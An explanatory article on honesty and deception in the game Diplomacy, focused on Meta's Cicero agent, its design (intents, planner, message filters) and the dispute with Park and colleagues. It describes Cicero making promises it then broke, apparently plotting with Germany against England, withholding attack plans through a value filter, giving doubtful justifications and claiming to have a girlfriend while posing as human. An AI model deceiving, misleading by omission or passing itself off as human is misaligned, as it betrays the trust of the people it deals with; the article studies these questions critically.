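# Honesty and deception by AI agents in Diplomacy and negotiation

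## How Diplomacy works and what counts as deception in it

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling a European great power in the years before the First World War. The players negotiate in private, write down their moves in secret and then reveal them all at once. Nothing they say to each other is binding. The American designer Allan Calhamer completed the game in 1954, and hobbyists have since played it face to face, by post and online. It attracts artificial intelligence researchers because it combines strategy with negotiation. To get help from human players, a program has to persuade them to give it, and then decide whether to keep its side of the bargain.

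In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an agent that negotiated with people in ordinary English, and described it as "largely honest". In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it had planned deceptions. The two sides disagree partly about what Cicero did and partly about what counts as deception. Their dispute also raises the more general question of whether honesty helps or hurts a negotiating agent.

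### The board, the turn and the arithmetic of support

The map has 34 supply centers, the provinces that count toward winning, and each one supports a single army or fleet. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), every power starts with three centers except Russia, which has four, and the other twelve start unoccupied. A player who reaches 18 centers wins outright. Players can also agree to end the game before then, and everyone who still has a piece on the board shares equally in a draw. The only element of chance is the lottery that assigns countries to players.

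In the face-to-face game, players talk for half an hour before the first turn and a quarter of an hour before each later one. They "may say anything they wish", and even a written agreement is not binding. In the online form that Meta AI describes, players talk in private, one-on-one conversations. Each player then writes an order for every army and fleet, instructing that unit for one turn. All orders are revealed at the same time, so a player learns whether an ally kept a promise only when it is too late to respond. Hobbyists call this ordinary game full-press Diplomacy, and the version without communication no-press.

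All units have the same strength, and a province holds only one. An attacker must be stronger than the defender, so a single unit can never push out another that stays put. It needs support from a neighboring unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. The supporting unit may belong to another player.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a study of how Cicero and people communicate in the game, uses examples in which Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak, the strait to the west of Sweden, and England has one in Norway. Suppose a Russian fleet also holds Sweden, a supply center. England promises to support a German attack on Sweden, and Germany orders its fleet there.

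| England's order for the fleet in Norway | German strength | Russian strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the German move to Sweden | 2 | 1 | Germany takes Sweden; the Russian fleet must retreat |
| Hold in Norway | 1 | 1 | Nothing moves |
| Support the Russian fleet in Sweden | 1 | 2 | Nothing moves |

Germany gives the same order in every row, so England's choice decides the fight. England could also attack Germany instead of just staying out. If its fleet in Norway attacks the Skagerrak with support from a second English fleet in the North Sea, the attack has a strength of 2. The German fleet, still there because its own attack failed, has a strength of 1 and has to retreat. Diplomacy players call an attack on an ally a stab.

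Capturing even one center from a neighbor matters a lot, because players adjust their units to match their centers after each Fall turn. The player who captures the center gains a unit, and the neighbor loses one. Calhamer points out in *Introduction to Diplomacy* (1975) that a player with five units who takes a center from a neighbor with four then has six against three.

Once the twelve neutral centers have been taken, a power holds about five on average and can gain more only by taking them from other players. Two equal powers fighting each other tend to deadlock, so a player needs an ally to outnumber an opponent. Calhamer therefore says the skill of the game lies in getting onto the larger side. Yet only one player can reach 18 centers, so an alliance between two players who both want to win outright has to end at some point, and the player who ends it gains most if the other does not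 expect it. *It Takes Two to Lie*, a study by Peskov, Cheng and colleagues of messages between experienced players, likewise observes that a betrayal has to surprise its victim to succeed. A player who intends to leave an alliance therefore has a strong reason to sound loyal until the orders are revealed.

### Why anyone believes a promise

Economists call this kind of talk "cheap talk", meaning communication that is free to send and binds nobody. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, add that the listener cannot verify it. In a strictly zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, such talk carries no information, as Wolitzky (2024) notes in the lecture *Cheap Talk*. A listener has grounds to believe it only if the two sides' interests overlap to some extent. Diplomacy's seven players compete for a fixed number of centers, but any two of them can have a good deal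 in common at the expense of a third.

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement about what the speaker will do. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker does best by carrying it out. In one of their examples, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between hunting stag and hunting rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter, who has no competition, gets 8.

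In a stag hunt, Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis earns 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the announcement is self-committing. It is not self-signaling, because Artemis would want Calliope to believe her even if she planned to hunt rabbit, since she would then earn 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that Calliope should not believe the announcement. Farrell and Rabin find his argument strong but suspect that the announcement would still do much to get both players to hunt stag. They also note that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

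England's promise to Germany is at best like Artemis's. England wants Germany to believe it in any case. Whether England then wants to keep it depends on whether the position on the board makes a weaker Russia worth more to England than a vulnerable German fleet.

Some agreements are much less tempting to break. Calhamer recommends that neighbors agree to keep out of certain border provinces that contain no supply centers, as Germany and Russia might with Silesia, Prussia, Livonia and the Baltic Sea. These pacts tend to last because a player who breaks one captures no supply center on the first move, and the victim can respond from then on. A high rate of kept promises is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless many of those promises were worth breaking.

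### Lies, broken commitments, changes of mind and misleading truths

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false, made to another person so that this person will believe it. It is still a lie if the statement turns out to be true or the listener doesn't believe it. The Diplomacy rulebook gives an example in which the Russian player tells Germany that he will move his army out of Prussia, then orders it to hold. Germany orders an army from Berlin to Prussia and a fleet from Kiel to Berlin, but neither can move because the Russian army is still in Prussia. This was also premeditated deception, because the Russian player already planned to break his promise when he made it.

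A broken commitment is an action that differs from what the agent told another player it would do, whatever the reason. In an example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden but attacks England in Norway instead. Broken commitments are easy to count because an observer needs only the messages and the orders, but the count includes accidents such as mistyped orders. A player may also lie about having mistyped an order to cover up a deliberate move, and the victim has little means of telling this from a real accident. In one game that Peskov and colleagues recorded, Russia failed to deliver on two promises in a row. The other players took its apologies for lies, and Russia was soon finished.

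A player can break a commitment without having lied if it sincerely changes its mind. For example, Germany might agree to move to Sweden and mean it, then notice a French threat and send the fleet to defend Denmark without telling England. Wongkamjan and colleagues still class this as deception, although they grant that Germany may not have intended to deceive, because England is left with a false belief and may waste a support order on it. Others will find that too strict, since Germany was sincere when it agreed. Germany's fault, if there is one, is that it didn't tell England about the change before the deadline. How serious this is seems to depend on whether Germany had time to write and whether it kept quiet because England's mistake suited it.

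A player can also deceive without making a false statement or breaking a promise. Diplomacy Across the Board's *How to Play Diplomacy Part 4 Deceptions* (2018) describes a case in which England never promised France peace, but let France go on trusting it and then attacked. This is deceit by omission. A player can also mislead with a true statement. Suppose Germany asks England whether it is in touch with Russia. England replies, accurately, that Russia has not written since the spring, but leaves out that England wrote to Russia an hour ago. Neither of these is a lie on the traditional definition. Counting lies would therefore miss them, which matters in practice because some of the best players, according to Wongkamjan and colleagues, deceive on purpose without ever saying anything untrue.

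The lines between these categories are not always clear. *Applying the Way of the Owl* (Munro 2006), an experienced player's essay on lying, describes offering two players support into the same supply center. At least one of them will be disappointed, but until the deadline Munro could still keep either offer. He wonders whether the offers were lies when he made them or became lies only afterwards. Calhamer reports that some players routinely agree with everyone and choose which agreements to keep as they write their orders. Such a player knows that the promises cannot all be true but may not believe that any particular one is false.

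### Two ways to define deception, and what they mean for a machine

Deception means causing false beliefs in others to gain something, and it can be done through lies, misleading truths and some omissions. Philosophers have mostly defined it by what the speaker intends and believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition, that to deceive is to intentionally cause a belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deception, unlike lying, has to succeed, so if the listener sees through it, the speaker has only attempted to deceive.

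Park and colleagues instead call a system deceptive if it engages in the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" to achieve something other than telling the truth. This requires a regular pattern that serves whatever the system was trained or built to achieve, such as winning a game, so a chance error does not qualify. The system need not literally have beliefs or intentions. Outside AI, at least one earlier author similarly defined lying as behavior whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information.

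The two definitions usually agree about a human player but can lead to opposite conclusions about a program. For example, an agent might work out a plan, send an ally a message that matches it, compute a better plan a few minutes later and attack that ally. The message was honest, judged by what the agent "intended" when it wrote it. But if this happens game after game, and the agent wins because its allies trust its messages and leave their borders open, Park and colleagues' definition may well count the behavior as deception even though each message was sincere.

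The mental definition requires deciding whether a program believes or intends anything, and philosophers disagree about that. Park and colleagues think a case can be made that some current systems do, because attributing beliefs and goals to them explains their behavior so well, but they designed their definition not to depend on this. In practice, an observer can sometimes use a substitute for beliefs and intentions. Cicero, for instance, bases its messages on a set of planned moves, so researchers can compare the messages with the plan. The behavioral definition avoids the question of machine minds, but it is little help in judging a single message, and someone still has to decide whether the false beliefs a system produces in others result from what it is optimizing or from incompetence.

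The traditional definition of lying requires the speaker to believe that the listener is a person, and the encyclopedia lists robots among those nobody can lie to. By this definition, a human player who knowingly gives a false plan to a Diplomacy program is not lying to it.

### Lying within the rules

The rules of Diplomacy allow players to lie. Black, in *Thaddeus Speaks*, goes further and argues that this isn't lying, because the players agree to such conduct when they sit down to play, much as American football players agree to feints. The philosopher Thomas Carson similarly argues that hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits and expect the same in return aren't lying, because they don't vouch for the truth of what they say.

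The comparison with football only partly fits Diplomacy, because a promise of support is useless unless the ally relies on it, while a football player does not need the other team to trust him next week. Munro defends the well-timed lie as a necessary tool but holds that the truth matters far more for most of the game. Diplomacy World's *How to Lie* says that many players read the rule that agreements are not binding as an instruction to lie at every opportunity, and calls this unwise.

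Diplomacy's rules permit lying, but they don't determine how often an agent will lie or what it gains by lying. Among people, outright lies seem to be fairly rare. Peskov and colleagues asked players to mark, when sending each message, whether it was a lie, and paid a $10 bonus for the most successful lies. Senders marked close to 5 percent of the 17,289 messages as lies.

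## Meta's case that Cicero negotiated honestly

Cicero learned to negotiate by imitating human players, including some who lied. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper that introduced the agent, its developers at Meta nevertheless write that they controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", even though dishonesty is common in the game (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022).

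Mike Lewis, one of the paper's authors, explained the qualification in a tweet. According to *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay critical of Meta, Lewis wrote that Cicero's messages correspond to actions it "currently" plans to take, and added, "However, sometimes it changes its mind…" Valuetainment's *Study*, a news item, quotes Meta as claiming that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. By this standard, Cicero could break a promise and still have been sincere, as long as it planned to keep the promise when it made it.

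Meta's case rests on how the team built Cicero, not on a count of the promises it kept. In its announcement, Meta AI (2022) describes four steps behind each message. Cicero first predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far. It then refines those predictions with a planning algorithm and chooses moves for itself and for the player it is writing to. A language model writes several candidate messages based on those moves, and a set of filters discards the bad ones.

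### Training the language model to match words to plans

The team started with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model already trained on internet text. They obtained records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, including 40,408 with dialogue, which contained 12.9 million messages. The model learned to predict each message from the earlier conversation, the state of the board, recent orders and the sender's rating. During play, the team set the rating to the highest of five bands so that Cicero would imitate stronger players.

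A model that only imitates people will also imitate their lies. The team therefore gave it another input, the intent, a set of planned moves for the sender and the recipient. For example, if Cicero is playing France and its intent has England supporting a French army into Burgundy, the model might generate a message asking England for that support.

The game records didn't show what the human players were planning when they wrote each message. The orders they went on to give are an unreliable substitute. Suppose England promises to support a French army from Belgium to Holland, and then attacks Belgium. If the team had labeled the promise with the attack, the model would have learned to lie by promising support when it planned to attack. The final orders are also the wrong label for a player who was sincere but changed plans later in the turn.

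The team instead trained a second model to infer, from a conversation, the orders that a truthful player would give. This required examples of truthful players, but the team had no record of who had lied. It therefore used a dialogue model to estimate, for each turn, how likely it was that someone would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The team then removed the 5 percent of turns with the highest estimates. That figure is a cutoff the team chose, not an estimate of how often people lie, and the method would tend to miss lies that the victim never noticed.

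The second model then labeled every message in the data, including the lies. For each message, it received the conversation only up to that point, so later changes of plan could not affect the label. The team also inserted a line from each player confirming that they had entered their orders, so that the conversation seemed to end in agreement. England's false promise would carry the label "support Belgium to Holland", the move it promised. The dialogue model could learn from liars' messages without learning to lie, because the words and the plan matched in its training data.

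Bakhtin and colleagues checked this method on 194 hand-labeled messages. The simplest version of the labeling model produced the right orders for 77 percent of them, and the final version for 97 percent. Removing the suspected lies raised the figure from 93 to 97 percent, and other changes produced the rest of the improvement. The test measures how well the labels fit human messages, not how often Cicero's own messages were true.

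A second test addresses that question more directly. Two expert players, who both co-wrote the paper, rated messages that different versions of the model wrote in 126 game situations, without knowing which version had written which. They judged 93 percent of the messages from Cicero's dialogue model to be consistent with its plan, compared with 83 percent for a version that saw the board but no intents and 76 percent for one that saw only the conversation. Intents helped, but about one message in 14 still conflicted with the plan behind it. The messages had not been filtered, and the experts had picked the situations because they were interesting, so the rate in ordinary play may have been lower.

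### How Cicero chose its moves

During play, the intents came from a planning algorithm that predicted what the other players would do and looked for a good response. Imitation alone is a poor basis for such predictions. In one of the paper's examples, an imitation model gives England a 94 percent chance of moving an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to move the army to Belgium, although England never agreed. The model then gives an 85 percent chance that England will move to Belgium. People usually write such messages only after a real agreement, so the model treats the message as evidence of one.

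The team's planner, called piKL, corrects for this by also considering what each player stands to gain. It treats each turn as a small game in which player *i* chooses a policy πᵢ, meaning a probability for every possible set of orders, to maximize

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected score when the other players follow the policies π₋ᵢ. The "anchor policy" τᵢ is the imitation model's prediction of what a person would do in this position after this conversation. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the player's policy departs from that prediction, and λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from it.

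The algorithm approaches a solution over many rounds. In each round, it makes the probability of a set of orders *a* proportional to τᵢ(*a*) · exp(Qᵢ(*a*)/λ), where Qᵢ(*a*) is the expected score from those orders against the other players' current policies. It then averages the results over all rounds.

Suppose the imitation model gives England a 90 percent chance of keeping a promise to Cicero and a 10 percent chance of attacking instead, and an attack would raise England's expected score by 0.03, where the maximum score is 1. With λ at 0.3, a single update raises the chance of an attack only to 11 percent. With λ at 0.01 the chance is 69 percent, and with λ at 0.001 an attack is practically certain. Since a given opponent might or might not stick closely to what they had said, Cicero planned with a range of λ values from 0.001 to 0.3. It gave a promise less weight when breaking it would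 raise the other player's expected score, but had no separate component for judging whether other players were lying.

The expected scores come from a value function, which estimates how well each player will do from a given position. The team trained it by having the agent play against itself, with a version of piKL keeping its play close to human play. The value function takes in the board and recent moves but no messages.

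The paper illustrates the planner with a game in which Cicero, as France, offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees and asks only that Cicero pull back its fleet, Cicero predicts that England will probably withdraw, and pulls back as agreed. If England answers with hostility, Cicero attacks. If England agrees on the condition that Cicero also move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

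Once it has predicted the other players' moves, Cicero picks the set of orders *a* with the highest value of

uᵢ(*a*, π₋ᵢ) + λ log τᵢ(*a*), with λ = 0.003

The first term is the expected score. The second is higher for orders that a person would be likely to give after the same conversation, which are often the orders Cicero has agreed to, but its weight is only 0.003. Suppose the imitation model gives an 80 percent chance to the orders that keep a promise and a 2 percent chance to an attack on the ally. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 3.7, which comes to 0.011 after multiplying by the weight. Cicero will therefore attack if doing so adds more than about one percentage point to its expected score.

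Capturing one supply center can be worth much more than that. In the league where Cicero played, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their final number of centers. Suppose six surviving players hold 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 4 centers. The player with five gets 12 percent of the score. If that player takes one center from a neighbor with four just before the game ends, the share rises to 17 percent.

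Consistency with the dialogue thus served mainly to break ties. Bakhtin and colleagues similarly say that it led Cicero to prefer consistent orders when several had similar predicted values. They also acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the course of a game. The value function may have learned that people tend to retaliate against an attack, since its input included recent moves. But its input did not include the messages, so it could not distinguish an attack that broke a promise from one on a player to whom Cicero had promised nothing.

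The rule for choosing moves therefore did little to make Cicero keep its word. The case for its honesty depends on Cicero not making promises it already planned to break.

### Basing each message on the current plan

The Cicero team always gave the language model the agent's real plan for the current turn. A designer who wanted a deceptive agent could instead have had it plan an attack and given the language model a friendly intent. Noam Brown, one of the paper's authors, emphasized in a December 2022 Reddit question session, where the team answered as MetaAI_Official, that "CICERO always inputs the action it actually intends to take." According to the paper, supplying the real plan maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate.

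For the recipient's half of the intent, Cicero considered only moves that the recipient might plausibly make, either because they were good for that player or because they were likely given the conversation. It then chose the one that was best for itself. Its proposals were often good for both sides, which is one sense in which Cicero could be "helpful". Choosing moves this way was also how Cicero tried to steer other players.

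The method is weaker when Cicero plans to attack the player it is writing to. People rarely announce such plans, so the training data contained few messages with a hostile intent. Bakhtin and colleagues note that these intents were sometimes unlike anything the language model had been trained on. Cicero's messages were therefore probably least reliable when it was planning an attack, which is also when a player has the most reason to lie.

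Promises about later turns had a weaker basis too. The planner worked out moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitates people supplied the moves for later turns. In a test game, Italy told Cicero, playing Austria, that a joint campaign against Turkey would need Austrian help in 1902. Cicero replied that it would be happy to help. The reply may have reflected what a human playing Austria would probably do next, but the planner had not worked out any moves for 1902.

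Even for the current turn, the plan could change after Cicero had sent a message. Cicero recomputed its intents each time it sent or received a message, and at the deadline it played the latest version. A better offer from Germany could therefore lead it to break a promise it had sincerely made to England. In the Reddit session, Alexander Miller, another author, wrote that Cicero did not always follow through on what it had discussed because it might change its mind, but that it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. The Diplomacy champion Andrew Goff, who worked on the project, replied as MetaAI_Official that Cicero "only ever 'lied' by accident". Goff had been able to look "under the hood" during games and said that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them.

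A sincere player who changes plans can still warn an ally before the deadline, but no rule made Cicero do so. A separate model determined whether Cicero wrote to each player, using the dialogue and the board but not Cicero's intents. The team added two rules to make Cicero write more often. Under the first, it tried to contact every player at the start of each turn in the first two years. Under the second, it wrote to a player when its initial plan for the turn involved the two of them supporting each other or attacking a common opponent. Neither rule covered a plan that Cicero had just dropped. Any later message would have been based on the new plan, but Cicero might not have sent one.

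The league's five-minute turns led to another compromise. To answer quickly enough, the team ran the conversation with each player on a separate machine and used a further machine to keep Cicero's orders up to date. A new message from Germany did not interrupt the machine writing to England. According to the paper's supplement, messages could therefore be "slightly stale" with respect to conversations with other powers. Brown's statement that Cicero always used its actual plan describes the design accurately, but in league play the plan behind a message could be slightly out of date when Cicero sent it.

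### Filtering out contradictions and leaks

The language model sometimes wrote messages that contradicted Cicero's planned orders. To catch these, the team added a filter that compares how likely those orders seem before and after a candidate message. If Cicero plans to attack England, a message promising England peace should make the attack seem less likely. The filter discards messages that lower the probability of the planned orders by more than a set amount.

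The team calibrated the filter on 1,013 messages from five games by an early version of the agent. Experts had found that 20 of these messages contradicted the intent behind them. The filter caught 13 of the 20, or 65 percent, and also removed 24 percent of the other messages. At these rates, seven of the roughly 760 messages Cicero sent would be contradictory, or just under 1 percent. This low rate is among the best evidence for Meta's claim, but it rests on only 20 cases. In live games, the filter removed about 19 percent of the messages the model generated.

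The filter may also have worked poorly against surprise attacks. The team set its threshold at a drop of 0.005. If this means a simple difference in probability, as the supplement's description suggests, the filter could not catch a false reassurance about an attack that already seemed less than 0.5 percent likely.

A second filter was meant to protect Cicero's interests. An agent that bases its messages on its real plans may reveal them to the player it is about to attack. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to announcing in rock-paper-scissors that one will play rock. For each candidate message, the filter predicted how the recipient would respond and estimated what Cicero's planned move would then be worth. It operated when the choice of message made a noticeable difference, roughly 15 percent of the time. It dropped the three lowest-valued messages out of eight, and Cicero picked at random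 from the rest. Human experts preferred the accepted messages to the rejected ones 62 percent of the time.

If Cicero plans to attack England, a message that reveals the attack will have a low value, because England can prepare for it. A promise of peace will have a high value, because England may leave its centers undefended. Only the first filter is meant to block such a promise. When both filters work, most of the remaining messages do not mention the attack.

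One of the paper's examples shows this kind of message, although the paper uses it to illustrate intents, not the filters. Cicero is playing England and intends to convoy an army to Norway and move a fleet into the Barents Sea against Russia. It tells Germany about both moves. It tells Russia only that it has kept its options open, and asks whether Russia would mind an English army in Norway. Cicero sent Russia the same message when its intent did not include the Barents Sea. The message contains nothing false, but it doesn't mention the fleet move.

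Meta's team was open about this. Brown wrote on Reddit that if Cicero chose to attack a player, "it might strategically withhold details of its plans from that player". Goff told Vice that Cicero would usually answer a specific question honestly. He also said it had learned on its own not to volunteer information, which seems to conflict with the team having designed a filter for this purpose. Withholding a plan is not lying, but it may count as deception under Park and colleagues' definition, since the value filter selects messages partly by how the recipient will act after reading them.

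Other filters targeted plain mistakes. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and together rejected 53 percent of candidate messages in the league games. The team also blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", because the model tended to make up details about its personal life and other things it had no information about. Some errors still got through. In a test game, Cicero, as Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later said that it was "not a fan" of the move. Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested it. Cicero had nothing to gain from this contradiction, which fits the team's view that many of its false statements were accidents. Critics point to other messages in the transcripts that they consider planned deception.

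### The league result

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between August 19 and October 13, 2022, and sent 5,277 messages. Its 82 opponents ranged from newcomers to experienced tournament players. They could not see each other's usernames, and Meta's team did not tell them that an AI was playing until the experiment was over. The team expected players to treat a known AI differently. In its earlier experiments with no-press Diplomacy, some people had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it.

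Cicero's mean score was 25.8 percent, against 12.4 percent for its opponents. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 percent each. Cicero ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. After one game, a player mentioned in a chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but no message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed.

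The result shows that an agent can beat most human players without a component for planning lies, but not that honesty was the reason. Goff made that stronger claim to Vice, saying that Cicero played better when it did not lie, and even when it openly announced its attacks. Many experienced players also think lying is usually poor strategy. But Bakhtin and colleagues report no league games by a version of Cicero that was free to lie. Emily Dinan, another team member, explained on Reddit that they had not tested a version without intents on people either, because it would probably frustrate players, who would soon recognize it as an AI.

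The team tested a version of Cicero without intents in simulated games. Against six agents that imitated humans, Cicero averaged a score of 32.0 percent with intents and 35.5 percent without them. Against six copies of Cicero, the version without intents scored 14.5 percent, almost exactly an equal share among seven players. The comparison is not a clean test of honesty, because removing the intents also meant turning off the filters, so more messages got through. The imitation agents were friendlier to players who wrote to them often, largely regardless of the messages' content.

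## The case that Cicero deceived its opponents

Meta's defense of Cicero rests on what the agent was planning when it wrote each message. Cicero's opponents could see only the messages and, later, the orders, and Park and colleagues judged the agent on that evidence. They concluded that it "turned out to be an expert liar" despite its developers' efforts, and that the transcripts contained many deceptions that Meta's paper had not reported. They describe four cases.

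Park and colleagues hold that an agent commits honestly only if it means the commitment at the time and later keeps it. A sincere promise that the agent later breaks fails only the second requirement. Meta's team conceded failures of that kind when it said that Cicero sometimes changed its mind. The sharpest disagreement is therefore over a promise that Park and colleagues say Cicero never intended to keep.

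### The North Sea promise in Game 438141

Cicero was playing France. The North Sea borders six supply centers, including London and Edinburgh, so a hostile fleet there seriously threatens England.

Cicero and Germany discussed which of them should move into the North Sea and, as Park and colleagues read the exchange, decided to invade. Cicero then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that England thought it had French support and that the two of them were ready to attack.

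Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero cannot have made a sincere promise and then changed its mind when it got a better offer, because it planned the betrayal with Germany before it allied itself with England.

Meta's explanation can still work if the plan changed twice. Cicero would have planned to attack England while writing to Germany, to protect England while writing to England, and to attack England again when it returned to Germany. The design allows this, because Cicero recomputed its plan whenever it sent or received a message. Bakhtin and colleagues report an average of 292 such messages per game. The league games lasted at most eight years, with two negotiating turns a year, so Cicero made about 18 new plans per turn. It would still be quite a coincidence if the plan changed each time in favor of the player Cicero was writing to.

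The promise may also have been false when Cicero sent it, but not part of a planned deception. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that "contradicted its plans". Cicero may have written to England based on an old plan, or its filter for contradictions may have missed this one, as it missed 7 of the 20 cases used to calibrate it. Either explanation would fit Goff's statement, posted as MetaAI_Official, that Cicero lied only by accident.

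Another possible explanation is that an intent could represent only part of a plan. It listed orders only for Cicero and the player it was writing to. The team had considered adding other players' moves but found that richer intents were harder to label and to choose. So when Cicero wrote to England, its intent would not have included a German fleet entering the North Sea. If Cicero's own part in the attack was only to stay out of the way, a friendly message to England would have been consistent with the intent. An intent also couldn't express a promise to defend England *if* someone invaded, because it listed definite orders. The language model was given all of Cicero's conversations, including the one with Germany, and had been trained on messages from human players, some of whom had reassured one neighbor while plotting with another.

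These explanations may excuse the promise, but they do much less to excuse what followed. By the time Cicero wrote to Germany again, England had a false belief, which Cicero described in its message. Cicero went ahead with the attack and left England to rely on the promise. Even a player who had sincerely changed plans twice would be deceiving England by keeping quiet at that point.

### The demilitarized zone, the attack on Russia and the girlfriend

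In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area that both would keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Park and colleagues classify this as a betrayal. The order of events fits a change of mind, but no offer from Germany prompted it.

It is also unclear how much of a plan Cicero had in the first place. A demilitarized zone is useful mainly if it lasts for several turns, and Cicero's planner planned only the current turn. In *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain that leaving later turns to an imitation model saved time, and that choosing the best future moves mattered less because future positions were so uncertain.

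Cicero may have offered such agreements partly in imitation of expert players. The team gave the language model examples written by Diplomacy experts to improve the style of its opening messages. In one of the two examples in the supplement, Austria offers Germany demilitarized zones in Tyrolia and Bohemia. Cicero could thus propose a lasting peace because good players often do, even though its worked-out plan to keep the peace covered only one turn. Saying that it later "changed its mind" suggests that it had a settled intention about the following turns, which it did not.

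In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. The Russian player asked why and said Cicero was now obviously a threat to everyone. Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take the "guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then betray it.

If that was the real reason, Cicero changed its plan because it expected an attack, as a human player might. Its planner predicted other players' moves, so it could have expected Russia to attack Austria. But the language model that wrote the answer received only the planned orders, not the calculations behind them. Bakhtin and colleagues say that intents gave Cicero little control over how it explained its actions. The team trained a classifier to catch bad justifications, but it learned to distinguish human explanations from those of a weaker language model, so a false explanation could pass if it sounded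 human. Cicero's answer is therefore poor evidence of why it attacked.

The fourth case concerns what Cicero said about itself rather than its plans. After an infrastructure failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making the player trust it as a fellow human.

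Imitation is a simpler explanation. Players in online games write such things, and the team already knew that the language model invented details about its personal life. The model had no information about the outage, so it probably had no belief about where it had been. The reply was probably not a lie on the traditional definition, which requires the speaker to believe the statement is false.

The claim about a girlfriend did, however, reinforce the false belief that Cicero was human, which Meta wanted players to hold. Brown and colleagues write that they didn't tell players about the AI partly to see how well it could pass as human. They also worried that unnatural message timing might give it away. The website told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, and Meta later asked the players for permission to publish their conversations. The girlfriend claim was probably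 an accident, but the concealment of Cicero's identity was deliberate, and Meta is more responsible for that than the program is.

### How sincere messages can add up to deception

Cicero could mislead an ally even if every message matched its plan at that moment. It could change the plan after making a promise, no rule required it to tell the ally, and it gave little weight to what it had said when choosing its orders. Making a promise could even lead Cicero to break it, because Cicero used its conversations to predict other players' moves, and the promise could change what it expected the ally to do.

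Suppose Cicero, playing France, estimates a 25 percent chance that England will leave its coast undefended. Attacking would raise Cicero's expected score by 0.05 if the coast is open and lower it by 0.02 if England defends. On average, the attack would change the score by 0.25 × 0.05 − 0.75 × 0.02 = −0.0025, so Cicero plans to keep the peace and sincerely promises to do so.

England believes the promise and replies that it will send its fleets north. Cicero now estimates an 80 percent chance that the coast will be open, which makes the attack worth 0.80 × 0.05 − 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.036. In the earlier example of Cicero's rule for choosing orders, the penalty for breaking a promise was about 0.011. With a penalty of that size, Cicero attacks. It planned to keep the promise when it made it, but changed its plan because England believed the promise.

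Bakhtin and colleagues explain that when Cicero coordinates an attack with an ally, its prediction of the victim's moves must allow for the victim not knowing the plan. Cicero therefore predicted each player's moves from its own conversation with that player. If it was planning with Germany to attack England, its forecast for England would reflect the reassurances it had given England, and not its messages to Germany. Any good human player reasons the same way, but this allowed Cicero to exploit a false belief that its own messages had created, without having set out to create it.

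Cicero's promises about later turns were probably biased as well. They reflected a forecast of what a person would do, but the planner chose the actual orders when the turn came. If people keep their agreements more often than the planner does, Cicero will regularly promise more than it delivers. These false promises will tend to favor Cicero even if none of them is planned.

The value filter raises a different problem because it operated before Cicero sent a message. It scored each candidate message by its expected benefit to Cicero, assuming the recipient did not know Cicero's planned orders. The filter was used when the best and worst of eight candidates differed in expected score by at least 0.007, or by a factor of 1.1. The average player scores about 0.143, so fairly small differences were enough. Brown and colleagues write that their filters chose messages partly to "influence the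 partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent".

If Cicero was already planning an attack and the filter removed the messages that would have revealed it, a later change of plans does not excuse the omission. Noam Brown did not deny that Cicero withheld such plans. In Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, he said that "deception exists on a spectrum", that the team was filtering out the most extreme forms, and that the bot would sometimes strategically leave out information. Brown claimed less than Goff, since he allowed that the team intended some milder deception.

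### Whether Meta's standard of honesty was too loose

Lewis's standard required a message to match Cicero's current plan, but a message could meet that standard and still be a poor guide to what Cicero would do at the deadline. Bakhtin and colleagues define an intent as the actions the two players will most likely take if no further dialogue occurs after the recipient gets the message. In a turn with 18 messages, further dialogue nearly always occurs.

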